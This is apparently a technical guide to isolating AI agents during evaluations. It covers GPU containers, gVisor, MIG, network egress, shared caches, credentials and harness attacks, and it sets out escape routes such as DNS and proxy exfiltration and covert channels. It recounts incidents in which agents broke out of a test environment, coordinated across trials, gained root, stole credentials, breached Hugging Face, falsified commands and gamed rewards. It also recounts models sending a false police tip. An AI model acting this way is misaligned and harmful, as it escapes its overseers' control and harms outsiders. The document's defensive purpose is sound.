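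A container uses the kernel part that the host has already loaded. It still needs the libraries and some device files, which are entries in `/dev` that programs open like files but that lead to a driver. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit supplies both. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, it works as follows:

1. A thin wrapper around runc receives the container's specification, adds a hook to it and passes it to runc. A hook is a program that runs at a set point while a container starts.
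2. runc creates the container and runs the hook before it starts the container's own program.
3. The hook reads the container's configuration, including which GPUs to provide, and calls another tool that puts the device files and driver libraries into the container.

The libraries come from the host rather than the image because their version has to match the kernel part.

The container has a file for each of its GPUs, such as `/dev/nvidia0`, and some shared files, such as `/dev/nvidiactl`. When a program needs GPU memory, a library calls `ioctl`, the system call for device-specific requests, on one of these files. The kernel passes the request to NVIDIA's driver, which carries it out with full kernel privileges.

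### What the earlier restrictions cover

A container's restrictions decide which GPUs it can open, but hardly limit what it can ask the driver to do with them.

| Restriction | What it still does | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Mount namespace | Shows only the device files placed in the container | Requests sent through those files |
| List of permitted devices | Stops the container from opening other GPUs | Requests to the permitted ones |
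| Processor and memory limits | Limit ordinary processor time and memory | GPU time and the GPU's own memory |
| Capabilities | Withhold root's other powers | Normal GPU use, which needs no capability |
| Seccomp filter | Blocks system calls that the program doesn't need | The data in an `ioctl` request, because the filter sees only its address |

The list of permitted devices is worth checking because it may let a container use more GPUs than its task needs. ssup2's *Container NVIDIA GPU* shows a list that gives one container access to four.

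A flaw in the part of the driver that runs in the kernel is a flaw in the host's kernel, and NVIDIA's driver has had many. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that one update in May 2026 fixed 14 flaws across Windows and Linux, the worst rated 8.8 out of 10. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24194* (2026) describes a flaw from the same month that could let an ordinary user gain privileges through the Linux driver's kernel code. Code in a container with a GPU is in much the same position as that user.

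The GPU can also read and write the computer's main memory directly, bypassing the checks that the processor applies to programs. A hardware unit called the IOMMU limits which parts of that memory each device can reach. Lin and colleagues showed that this limit is not always enough. Their unprivileged GPU program used electrical interference between memory cells to change bits in the GPU's memory, which gave it control of all the GPU's memory. It then gained root access on the host, even with the IOMMU on, because the driver trusted data that the GPU was allowed to write.

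The researchers used the same control of GPU memory to read another program's cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. They also altered a shared library's code, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80 percent to zero. An agent that could do this on a shared GPU could ruin another trial's result without escaping to the host.

The attack worked on one workstation GPU, the RTX A6000, with its memory error correction off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that leave error correction off by default on such cards. Turning it on can slow the card by up to 10 percent and take up 6 percent of its memory, but evaluators who run untrusted code on these cards should probably do so anyway. Most large models run on server GPUs with a different type of memory, and nobody had demonstrated such an attack on those when the paper appeared.

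### A flaw in the setup code

The toolkit's hook runs outside the container with high privileges, so it belongs to the sandbox's trusted computing base even though it finishes before the agent's first command. In July 2025 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in this code, which it rated 9.0 out of 10, or "Critical". According to the company's description in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an attacker could run code with elevated permissions through some of the hooks that prepare a container. The attacker could escape the container because this code could run in the context of the host system, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025).

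The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, and AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists 1.17.8 as the fixed version. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) describes another toolkit flaw, published a year later on 1 July 2026. Red Hat rates it 8.5 and lists versions up to 1.19.0 as affected. Updating the kernel and the GPU driver fixes neither flaw, so operators also have to track the toolkit's version.

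The hook runs before the agent can run anything in that container, so an agent could influence it mainly by supplying an image or starting more containers. A team that writes its own images and doesn't let agents start GPU containers is much less exposed to such flaws than a team that runs images from outside authors.

### gVisor: forwarding a checked set of requests

gVisor normally answers a program's system calls in its own kernel, the Sentry. GPU requests are an exception, because gVisor has no GPU driver of its own. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, the Sentry copies a request's parameters into its own memory, translates any addresses and file numbers in them, and then makes the same request to NVIDIA's driver on the host.

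The Sentry's seccomp filter permits only listed `ioctl` requests. gVisor's developers made the list by running many GPU programs and recording which requests they needed. By default, the list covers computation but not graphics or video. An operator can add those, but this exposes more of the driver.

This setup still protects the host from most flaws in the rest of Linux and from driver flaws in features that gVisor doesn't forward, but not from flaws in how the driver handles forwarded requests. gVisor doesn't check the memory areas that a program tells the GPU to use, and it adds no hardware isolation between programs on one GPU. Its developers therefore tell users to install NVIDIA's driver updates promptly.

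Updating the NVIDIA driver can be difficult with gVisor, because NVIDIA may change the format of driver requests in any release, and gVisor accepts only the driver versions it supports. Those versions follow the ones that Google's Kubernetes service offers. If NVIDIA releases an urgent fix in a version that gVisor doesn't yet support, a team has to delay the fix, give up gVisor's GPU support or pause its GPU trials.

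gVisor's developers describe the slowdown for GPU work as negligible. This is plausible because the calculations run directly on the GPU and only the requests pass through the Sentry.

### A whole GPU for one virtual machine

A virtual machine can have a physical GPU to itself. The host gives up the device and connects it to the virtual machine through VFIO, a part of Linux. VFIO provides direct access to a device within limits that the IOMMU enforces, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO*. NVIDIA's driver runs in the guest's kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it gains control of the guest but not of the host.

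Passthrough should also limit the damage from an attack like the one in *GPUBreach*, because the driver it corrupts would be in the guest. This is an inference from the design, since Lin and colleagues tested a GPU attached directly to the host. The host's security still depends on the IOMMU, the hypervisor and the GPU hardware. If the next trial gets the same card, a reset must also clear everything the previous trial left there.

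Docker Sandboxes supports GPU passthrough only as an experimental feature, according to Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough*. It requires a Linux machine with an x86-64 processor and a GPU that nothing else is using. The driver must match the guest's kernel exactly, so the operator has to rebuild a bundle of driver files after every Docker Sandboxes upgrade.

Kata Containers can take a GPU too. NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* lists one component that connects GPUs to VFIO and another that reports available GPUs to Kubernetes. Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* describes a set-up in which the virtual machine can receive a GPU only when it is created. The monitor in that set-up is QEMU, the large program that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from in Trail of Bits' test. The set-up takes NVIDIA's driver out of the host's kernel but may expose more monitor code than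 a smaller monitor would.

### One GPU in several slices

Giving every trial a whole GPU is expensive. An eight-GPU server can run only eight trials at once, so running 40 at once requires five servers. The usual way to share a GPU is time-slicing, in which programs take turns, but AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* warns that time-slicing provides no isolation.

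Some NVIDIA GPUs can instead divide their hardware into up to seven instances, using a feature called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). Each instance has its own processors and, according to NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide*, separate paths through the cache, memory controllers and memory. A program in one instance therefore can't slow a program in another by filling its cache, and a fault in one instance shouldn't stop the others. A server with eight of these GPUs can provide up to 56 instances, enough for 40 trials.

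The instances are small, however. A GPU with 80 GB of memory provides about 10 GB to each of seven instances. A model with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each needs

7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 GB

for its weights alone, so it wouldn't fit.

MIG divides the GPU but not the software that controls it. Containers on separate instances still send requests to one driver in the host's kernel, and a flaw in that driver can give an agent control of the host and every instance. An operator can't currently put gVisor between the containers and the driver, because gVisor doesn't support the device files that MIG uses.

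The hardware separation also has gaps. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module. They put two containers on separate MIG instances and found that both used the same set of hardware counters, which track how often the GPU reads each part of main memory. Each container also affected how quickly the shared driver responded to the other. One container could use the counters to send the other about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5 percent errors, which is fast enough to send a 50-character password in about a twentieth of a second.

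Code in one container could also often identify the language model running in a neighbouring container without that container's cooperation, and it estimated the length of the text being processed to within 4.6 tokens on average. NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse and untrusted customers don't share the link between processor and GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attacks don't require sharing that link. Like the shared files in `/proc`, the counters could let two supposedly independent trials exchange answers.

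| Arrangement | What it isolates | What trials still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Files, processes and networks | The host's kernel and GPU driver | A driver flaw can expose the host |
| gVisor | Most of the host's kernel | The GPU driver, for forwarded requests | Limited choice of driver versions |
| Whole GPU in a virtual machine | The host's kernel from the GPU driver | The hypervisor and other host hardware | One GPU per trial |
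| MIG instances in containers | GPU processors, cache and memory | The host's kernel, its GPU driver and some counters | Small, fixed instances |

For an agent that may attack its sandbox, a whole GPU in a virtual machine is the strongest of these arrangements. MIG is mainly useful for keeping trusted programs from disturbing each other, and gVisor is a reasonable choice when the team can't spare whole GPUs.

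### METR's rule

METR's Hawk doesn't pass GPUs to any of its hardened runtimes, although gVisor and Kata can both use GPUs in other set-ups. At the strict level, Hawk therefore refuses any service (one container of a sandbox) that requests a GPU.

An evaluator can lift the refusal with the setting `allow_gpu`. Each GPU service then runs as an ordinary container, and METR warns that the six capabilities of the container's root user act on the host's kernel. The service keeps the other strict settings, including the network rules, and the sandbox's other services keep their hardened runtime. Hawk still refuses the GPU service if the evaluator has chosen Kata or Nitro by name, so that a request for a virtual machine never produces an ordinary container.

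If the task also runs untrusted code, METR advises compensating with no internet access, closer monitoring and human approval of actions, or using dedicated machines. Cutting off the internet makes it harder for an agent to fetch a published exploit or send data out, and a reviewer may notice an attack before it runs. But these measures don't limit what an agent controls once it has taken over the kernel, and it could then switch off any monitoring on that host. A dedicated machine limits the damage because it holds no other trials.

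Splitting the sandbox into services can reduce the exposure further. The agent's shell can run in a hardened service without a GPU, while the GPU service runs only a fixed training program. This works only if the training program doesn't execute code that the agent wrote. Even a model file can be a problem, because some formats can contain code that runs when the file loads.

### Keeping the model on another machine

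If only the model under test needs a GPU, the simplest solution is to keep the GPU out of the sandbox. The model runs on a separate GPU server, and only its commands go into the sandbox, as in Hawk and in evaluations of commercial models. A team with its own copy of a model can do the same by running a model server that only the harness can reach.

The sandbox then needs no device files, toolkit or GPU driver, so the team can use gVisor or a microVM without any of the compromises above. The agent can still influence the text that reaches the GPU server, and a flaw in the server's software could make some text dangerous. But the agent can't run programs on the server or send requests to the driver.

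The same approach suits tasks where the agent needs to use a model but not change it. The harness can offer the model as a tool and limit how often the agent calls it.

Tasks that require training a model or writing GPU programs are harder to sandbox because the agent's code has to run on the GPU. The harness can send that code to a separate GPU machine for each job and return the results to the sandbox. The code can still reach NVIDIA's driver on that machine, so the team should assume that an agent might take the machine over, keep credentials and hidden answers off it, and rebuild it before another trial uses it.

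## Networks, shared files and credentials: ways out that a separate kernel leaves open

A separate kernel limits what an agent's code can take over, but the code can still use any access it already has, such as a network connection, a shared folder or a password. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, gives the example of an agent that reads a software project containing a hidden instruction to upload private data. If the sandbox has unrestricted internet access, the agent's code can send out everything it can read without attacking its virtual machine. Tuttle was writing for Vercel, which sells sandboxes with a network filter, but the example applies to any sandbox.

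Network access can also reach further than an evaluator intended. Tuttle mentions name servers that still answer queries from a sandbox with no other connection, software that treats an empty list of permitted sites as permitting every site, and trusted package services that forward traffic. In July 2026, agents left OpenAI's test environment through a package service.

### Docker's network modes

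According to Docker's *Networking overview*, a container started without a network option joins the "default bridge", a software switch on the host. The host sends the container's traffic out from its own IP address, so the container can reach the internet whenever the host can.

| Docker setting | Outside networks | Other containers |
|---|---|---|
| Default bridge | Yes | All those on the default bridge |
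| A bridge network that the operator creates | Yes | All those on the same network |
| A bridge network with `--internal` | No | All those on the same network |
| `--network=host` | Yes, under the host's own addresses | All those the host can reach |
| `--network container:<name>` | Same as the named container | Same as the named container |
| `--network=none` | No | None |

If 40 trials run on the default bridge, each can contact the other 39. An operator can prevent this by creating a network for each trial, because containers on different bridge networks can't normally reach each other. But Docker's standard settings provide address ranges for only 31 networks, including the default bridge, so the operator has to configure smaller ranges first. Each trial still has internet access unless the operator makes its network internal.

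A separate kernel doesn't change these defaults. Vercel's microVMs also start with unrestricted internet access until the user chooses a stricter policy.

DNS, the system that turns names such as `example.com` into addresses, needs its own rule. Code can put data in the name it looks up, and the lookup normally reaches whoever runs that domain. VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* reports such a leak in an Amazon service for running agents' code, and reports that the service's "sandbox" mode doesn't block all outgoing traffic. Vercel's strictest policy blocks DNS as well.

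### Rules inside and outside the sandbox

An operator can enforce network rules inside the sandbox, for example with a firewall in a virtual machine's own kernel. These rules restrict ordinary programs, but an agent with root in the guest can delete them. An agent with root in a default Docker container can't, because Docker withholds the capability to change network settings. Moving a trial from a container to a virtual machine can therefore let the agent remove such rules, even though it protects the host better.

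If the rule is enforced on the host, the agent has to find a flaw in the filter or a route around it. Vercel's filter runs on the host, and Tuttle explains that the host redirects all of a sandbox's outgoing TCP connections and DNS lookups through it. The first message of an encrypted connection normally contains the server's name in readable form. The filter checks that name and the server's address against the sandbox's policy, then allows or blocks the connection. Operators can change the policy during a run, so they can allow package downloads during setup and cut off the network before the agent's code starts.

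The filter doesn't decrypt the traffic on most permitted connections. It can tell which server the code contacts, but not what the code sends or what the server does with it. In October 2026 AIR, a security start-up, reported a flaw of this kind. According to Smalley, AIR used the way servers handle digital certificates to make an approved server pass data on to an unapproved one. The sandbox never contacted the unapproved server, so its traffic looked normal. AIR reported that Vercel said it needed time to work out a fix. AIR knew of no one who had used the flaw, but thought it had existed for a long time. Vercel's August challenge had offered rewards for defeating the filter as well as for escaping the microVM, as The Stack reported, so a well-paid search can miss such a route.

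### METR's deny-by-default network

METR's Hawk restricts network access by default. According to METR, a sandbox with no network configuration can reach only the cluster's DNS server and the other containers in its own trial. At the strict level, the evaluator names each permitted host, and Hawk rejects any task that requests internet access the evaluator hasn't granted.

Suppose a task has to install Python packages, so the evaluator permits `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`. On most strict sandboxes, a download works as follows:

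1. The installer sends its request to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the sandbox's behalf.
2. The proxy checks the host's exact name. Permission for `pypi.org` doesn't cover any other name, which is why the task needs both.
3. The proxy looks up the address and refuses private ones, so a permitted name can't lead to a machine on METR's internal network.
4. It checks the type of request. Web requests that fetch a page can pass, but requests that upload content can't.
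5. It makes the connection itself and logs the request.

The installer reads the proxy's address from a setting inside the sandbox, which the agent can change. Changing it doesn't weaken the rule, because the network outside the sandbox blocks every other route. Programs that ignore the setting can't connect, including some Java programs and browsers that an agent might legitimately need.

Data can still leave through a permitted host. METR warns that the proxy limits the type of request, but not what the web address or headers contain. A 50-character password fits easily into one address. On two of Hawk's networks for Kata virtual machines, which use a different proxy, an agent can also upload files to a permitted package index. METR blocks uploads to GitHub on these networks, though agents can still download code from it. An evaluator who can't accept this risk should install the packages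 in the image beforehand and permit no hosts.

A mistake in the settings can give a sandbox more access than the evaluator intended. At the standard level, Hawk grants internet access to a whole sandbox, so enabling it for one container also enables it for the others, except those with networking switched off. Hawk doesn't test a sandbox for leaks before a trial, so METR advises evaluators to read the final settings, with all defaults and overrides combined, before a sensitive run.

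### How agents left OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation was ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a software flaw into a working attack. An unreleased research model, trained to be persistent, did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards in its public products to measure their full ability.

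Each run had its own containers, with no direct route to the internet. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Artifactory could fetch files from outside the network, and many runs logged in to it with the same credential.

Agents had begun to misuse Artifactory two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent tried to reach the internet through it because a spreadsheet task referred to documents that the agent couldn't open. The attempt failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in the service. An internal team noticed some of this around that time.

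On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made it unavailable. The company then rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaw it had found. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

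Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July through another unreported flaw in Artifactory. That day they also set up a new message board in Artifactory, using folder names as messages. OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

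On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access in the virtual machine that ran their containers. OpenAI doesn't explain how. One of the two tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then bypassed those controls through Artifactory.

The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. On 11 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on one of its servers. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several groups of machines. In total they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part.

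OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the secret text that counted as a correct answer, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR understands that OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could probably have passed without attacking anyone.

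Both accounts connect the behaviour to impossible tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 (22 percent) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Checking that a task has a solution is therefore also a security measure, because it removes one reason for agents to search for a way out.

### Which boundaries failed, and when OpenAI noticed

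| Boundary | First failure in July | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No direct internet access | 8 July | Agents used Artifactory as a relay |
| Separation between trials | 8 July | Agents exchanged messages through Artifactory |
| Containers around the agents | 9 July | Two agents became root in the virtual machines below |
| Outbound network controls | 9 July | The controls refused a direct connection, but not the route through Artifactory |
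| Container around Artifactory | 19 July | Agents used a flaw in the host's kernel |

The agents reached the internet a day before any of them gained root access outside a container. A separate kernel for each sandbox could have contained the takeovers on 9 July, but it wouldn't have closed the route to Hugging Face. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a compromised hypervisor.

The kernel failure on 19 July came after the attack on Hugging Face and did not contribute to it. The container that failed held Artifactory, where agents had run their own code. CISA, the US cyber security agency, later added the kernel flaw, which was already public, to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*.

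That day, agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI's timeline lists this at 14:43 UTC, 76 minutes before root access through the kernel flaw at 15:59. A separate kernel around Artifactory would therefore probably not have protected the secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and the main text of OpenAI's report nevertheless describe the kernel flaw as the step that let agents move through the connected systems.

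Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems started the investigation that uncovered the connection. Almost eight days had passed since agents first ran code on a Hugging Face server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day.

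OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but staff saw the alert of 27 June and let the run continue. An alert protects outsiders only if someone has the authority and the will to stop the run. OpenAI has since moved high-risk runs into virtual machines and restricted the services they can reach.

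### Shared folders and the Docker socket

Docker can share any host folder with a container, including the host's entire file system. A virtual machine doesn't remove the danger of writable shares because, as Docker points out, an operator can share the same folders with it.

The safest choice is to share no folders with the sandbox and have the harness copy files in and out. If a task needs a large dataset, the operator can share it read-only. If the sandbox has to write to a shared folder, that folder should start empty and be used for only one trial.

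The Docker socket is the local connection through which programs send commands to the Docker daemon. Operators sometimes share it with a container so that the agent can start other containers. Anyone with access to the socket can use it to start a container with the host's whole file system mounted inside, so access is equivalent to root on the host unless the daemon runs in rootless mode. Sharing the socket file read-only doesn't help, because the agent can still send requests through it. The socket of containerd, the program the daemon uses to run containers, is just as sensitive, and iximiuz Labs names both as the usual targets in a Docker installation.

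An agent that must build containers should have its own Docker daemon inside a virtual machine, as in Docker Sandboxes. Operators should also check whether the host's daemon accepts commands over the network. Docker warns that containers may be able to reach the daemon this way even if a firewall blocks other machines.

### Files that outside programs trust

An agent can get code to run on the host without having access to it if a program there runs files the agent has written. A researcher might open a finished project in an editor that runs the project's setup scripts, or a scorer might load the agent's test file as code. The code then runs with the researcher's or the scorer's permissions, however strong the sandbox was.

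On 9 July, agents at OpenAI replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with one of their own, so that a later request for the trusted image could have delivered theirs. OpenAI's systems would have started the replacement automatically, but OpenAI found no evidence that any of them did.

An operator can guard against a swapped image by requesting images by checksum instead of by name. A checksum is a number computed from the image's contents, so Docker would reject an image with different contents. The harness should accept results only in simple formats such as plain text. If a scorer has to run the agent's code, it should use a new sandbox that contains no hidden answers. Researchers can also inspect finished projects in a sandbox rather than on their own machines.

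### Cloud credentials and stored keys

A server rented from a cloud provider can usually look up information about itself from a metadata service at a fixed network address. The reply can include temporary credentials with the permissions the owner gave the server. If a sandbox can reach this address, the agent inside may get the same permissions. According to VPN Central, 2025 research found that Amazon's code-running service exposed such credentials to code inside a microVM. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also collected credentials from metadata services there.

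METR blocks these addresses for every sandbox in its cluster, even if a task's settings allow them. Operators should also give the servers that run sandboxes as few permissions as possible, because an agent that escapes to the host can use those permissions.

Every program in a sandbox can read a key for another service that an operator has placed there, and an agent can copy the key and use it after the trial has ended. A proxy outside the sandbox can avoid this by adding the key to permitted requests. METR, Vercel and Cloudflare (2026) offer this. In Cloudflare's version, the sandbox trusts a certificate created only for it, which lets the proxy decrypt the request, add the key and forward the request over a new encrypted connection.

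The agent can't copy the key, but it can still use the proxy to do whatever the key permits, which could include deleting files. Operators should therefore use keys with narrow permissions. METR adds that some web pages repeat the headers they receive, which would show the key to the agent, so its rules can limit a key to particular pages.

A proxy protects only the evaluator's own keys. Agents can find other people's keys online, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, and use them through any permitted host that accepts them. METR's proxy can replace a key in the usual header, but it doesn't remove one that the agent puts elsewhere in a request.

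### Provider tools and services shared between runs

Several companies that sell access to models also offer tools, such as web search and code execution, that run on the companies' own servers. The harness turns these tools on when it calls the model. Like tools that run in the harness, they bypass the sandbox's network rules, so the model can have web access during a trial even if the sandbox has none.

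Evaluators should leave such tools off in offline trials and save the list of active tools with each result. They should also be careful about letting a sandbox contact a model provider directly, because an agent that has a key for the provider may be able to enable the tools itself.

Shared services such as package mirrors and caches can connect runs that have separate kernels and networks. Removing agents' permission to write files may not prevent this. METR found that the basic permission to install packages through Artifactory was enough for agents to operate a message board, because they could see which files others had requested and leave messages by requesting files themselves.

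Shared services can also preserve an attacker's work. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache and used it to regain administrator rights.

The simplest defence is to put the required packages in the image. If that isn't practical, the operator can give each trial its own mirror and delete the mirror afterwards. If that costs too much, a shared mirror should offer a fixed set of packages, have no internet access and keep each trial's requests hidden from the others.

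### Attacks on the harness

The harness reads everything a sandbox sends back, so it is exposed to the agent even if the network is off. It often holds the model's API key and decides the score. In the ExploitGym runs, agents tried to alter their logs, insert code into the evaluator's container and print text that would mislead the automatic grader. OpenAI says it observed attempts to alter the record of tool use, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors relied on. METR found small-scale falsification, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and METR notes that it had to leave much of its analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

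A harness can record the command it sends, but not which program runs in response, because an agent with root can replace programs in its own sandbox. With a container, an operator can compare the transcript with the processes visible on the host. Individual processes in a virtual machine aren't visible from the host, so the operator would need to run a monitor inside the guest, and an agent with root could tamper with that monitor.

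Harnesses can also have ordinary software flaws. Callahan (2026), in *DeepSeek Harness Sandbox Escape Lets AI Agents Disable Their Own Confinement*, reports that a missing authentication check let code in a container switch off its restrictions and gain full access to the system. A harness should therefore accept no control requests from the sandbox. It should treat the sandbox's output as text to store, never as instructions, and run with few permissions on a machine that holds no other secrets.

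### Permitted access to live websites

An agent can also harm outsiders by using a connection in ways its sandbox allows. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government bodies. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the models had submitted forms they shouldn't have, bypassed limits on access to public data and used basic software flaws to run commands. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide.

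*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that these actions took place during tests and internal use, and that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. After earlier incidents, Anthropic had acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company added explicit limits in the model's instructions, checks that a sandbox is sealed where it should be, and monitoring that can intervene during a run.

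A list of permitted sites wouldn't have stopped a model from sending a false tip to a site on the list. A rule like METR's, which blocks uploads, would have stopped most form submissions, because web forms usually upload their contents. It would have done less against a model that bypassed limits on reading public data. If a trial needs realistic websites, evaluators can run copies on an internal network, where submitted forms don't reach anyone outside.

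## When a container is enough for a trial and when it is not

An ordinary container is enough for a trial if the agent is unlikely to break out through the host's kernel, or if a breakout would do little harm. Evaluators can't measure the likelihood or the harm precisely, but answering seven questions in order helps them judge both.

| Question | A container may be enough | The trial needs stronger isolation |
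|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | It fails realistic escape tests | It can write or adapt exploits |
| Did anyone remove its safeguards? | It has its usual instructions and filters | Refusals or filters are off |
| Does the task reward attacking software? | Ordinary work with a known solution | Hacking tasks, or tasks that may be impossible |
| What shares the host? | Only trials from the same batch | The harness, secrets or other people's runs |
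| What can the sandbox reach? | Nothing outside itself | The internet or internal services |
| How many runs does the team plan? | Dozens or hundreds | Tens of thousands |
| What would an escape cost? | A new machine and some repeated runs | Stolen credentials or harm to outsiders |

One bad answer can outweigh six good ones. For example, even a weak model with an ordinary task shouldn't run beside production passwords. Different risks also need different remedies. A separate kernel helps when trials share a host, but it doesn't close a network route.

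Escape tests can understate a model's ability to escape. In 18 escape scenarios, the UK AI Security Institute found that each doubling of the computing budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. A model that fails on a small budget may therefore succeed in a longer trial. While the institute was developing the test, one model also escaped by a route the designers hadn't intended.

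After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during a hacking evaluation. In preliminary experiments, adding the company's production harness and instructions cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. These safeguards made the model less likely to compromise other systems but did not remove its ability to do so. A team that runs 100 times as many trials can therefore expect about as many compromises as it had without the safeguards.

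The question about rewards also applies to ordinary tasks that were not designed as hacking exercises. In one of OpenAI's training runs, an agent had to publish a post on a local social media site with a particular update time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to make itself root, and changed the time. It received a reward for this.

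### Three published policies

The UK AI Security Institute chooses how to isolate a model case by case. Its toolkit has separate grades for which tools the model gets, how well the sandbox protects the host, and what the network allows. The institute expects the senior person responsible for an evaluation to settle these with the evaluation's technical lead. They can then choose Docker, Kubernetes or, for high-risk work, full virtual machines.

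Separate grades let a team combine a light boundary around the host with a closed network, or a strong boundary with an open one, but they don't guarantee a good choice. In the institute's own test in July 2026, the agents ran in virtual machines but had open internet access, and the harm came through the network.

METR offers two ready-made levels, strict and standard. It recommends strict for every evaluation that can run that way and standard, usually an ordinary container, for the rest. But standard is the default unless the operator of the installation changes it. An evaluator can make one task stricter than the others in its set, but not looser. The standard level can also use a virtual machine on request, which adds a separate kernel but leaves the container's privileges and network settings to the task.

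For hacking evaluations, METR requires a network that is closed by default. It doesn't require a separate kernel, and only suggests that operators consider making gVisor the default on clusters used for these evaluations.

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI ordered every workload in its research container service into a microVM and at first blocked all their outbound traffic. Its longer-term rule requires "high-risk or untrusted" model code to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. Separate network controls at the sandbox and in the cluster's infrastructure also restrict that code, so an agent that defeats one set still faces the other. High-risk workloads can't reach the internet directly or through another service, but they may use a service that supplies cached web content if their work needs it.

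The rule doesn't define untrusted code. If the term covers everything a model writes, the rule rules out ordinary containers for OpenAI's research. If researchers may class a coding benchmark as low-risk, the rule depends on the same kind of judgement as the UK institute's policy.

### The argument for a hardened container

Every successful escape in the UK institute's March 2026 test used a publicly known weakness. A patched host with correct settings removes most of these weaknesses. If the host also holds no credentials or other work, an agent that does escape gains control of a machine that the team planned to delete after the trial.

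Defenders of this position can add that a team should use its limited time on the parts most likely to fail. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor had been dependable across the company's products, while a proxy Anthropic wrote itself let data out. Virtual machines also cause problems. When Anthropic's Cowork product ran the whole agent inside one, any failure at start-up made the product unusable, and customers' security software couldn't see what happened inside.

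Anthropic's record supports using well-tested boundaries in general, but it comes from gVisor and virtual machines, so it provides little evidence about runc. The disposable host is usually a virtual machine itself, so people who take this position still rely on a hypervisor. They accept sharing one kernel across a batch of trials instead of giving each trial its own.

### The argument for a kernel per sandbox

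In April 2026, Superuser, a publication about open-source infrastructure, reported on a panel of engineers from Ant Group, Google and NVIDIA. Xu Wang, who founded Kata Containers, compared code written by a model to a stranger's code on a public cloud. Nobody can vouch for either, so the operator should treat both as hostile.

Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, made a similar case on 1 July, a week before agents left the company's test environment. According to The Stack, he warned that an overzealous model might try to become root merely to be helpful. He preferred microVMs to gVisor because an attacker could take over gVisor's kernel and then attack the host's. Narasimha accepts either, but makes the harsher assumption that a hidden instruction in a document may already have given an attacker full control of the agent, so a model's good record is no reason to weaken its sandbox.

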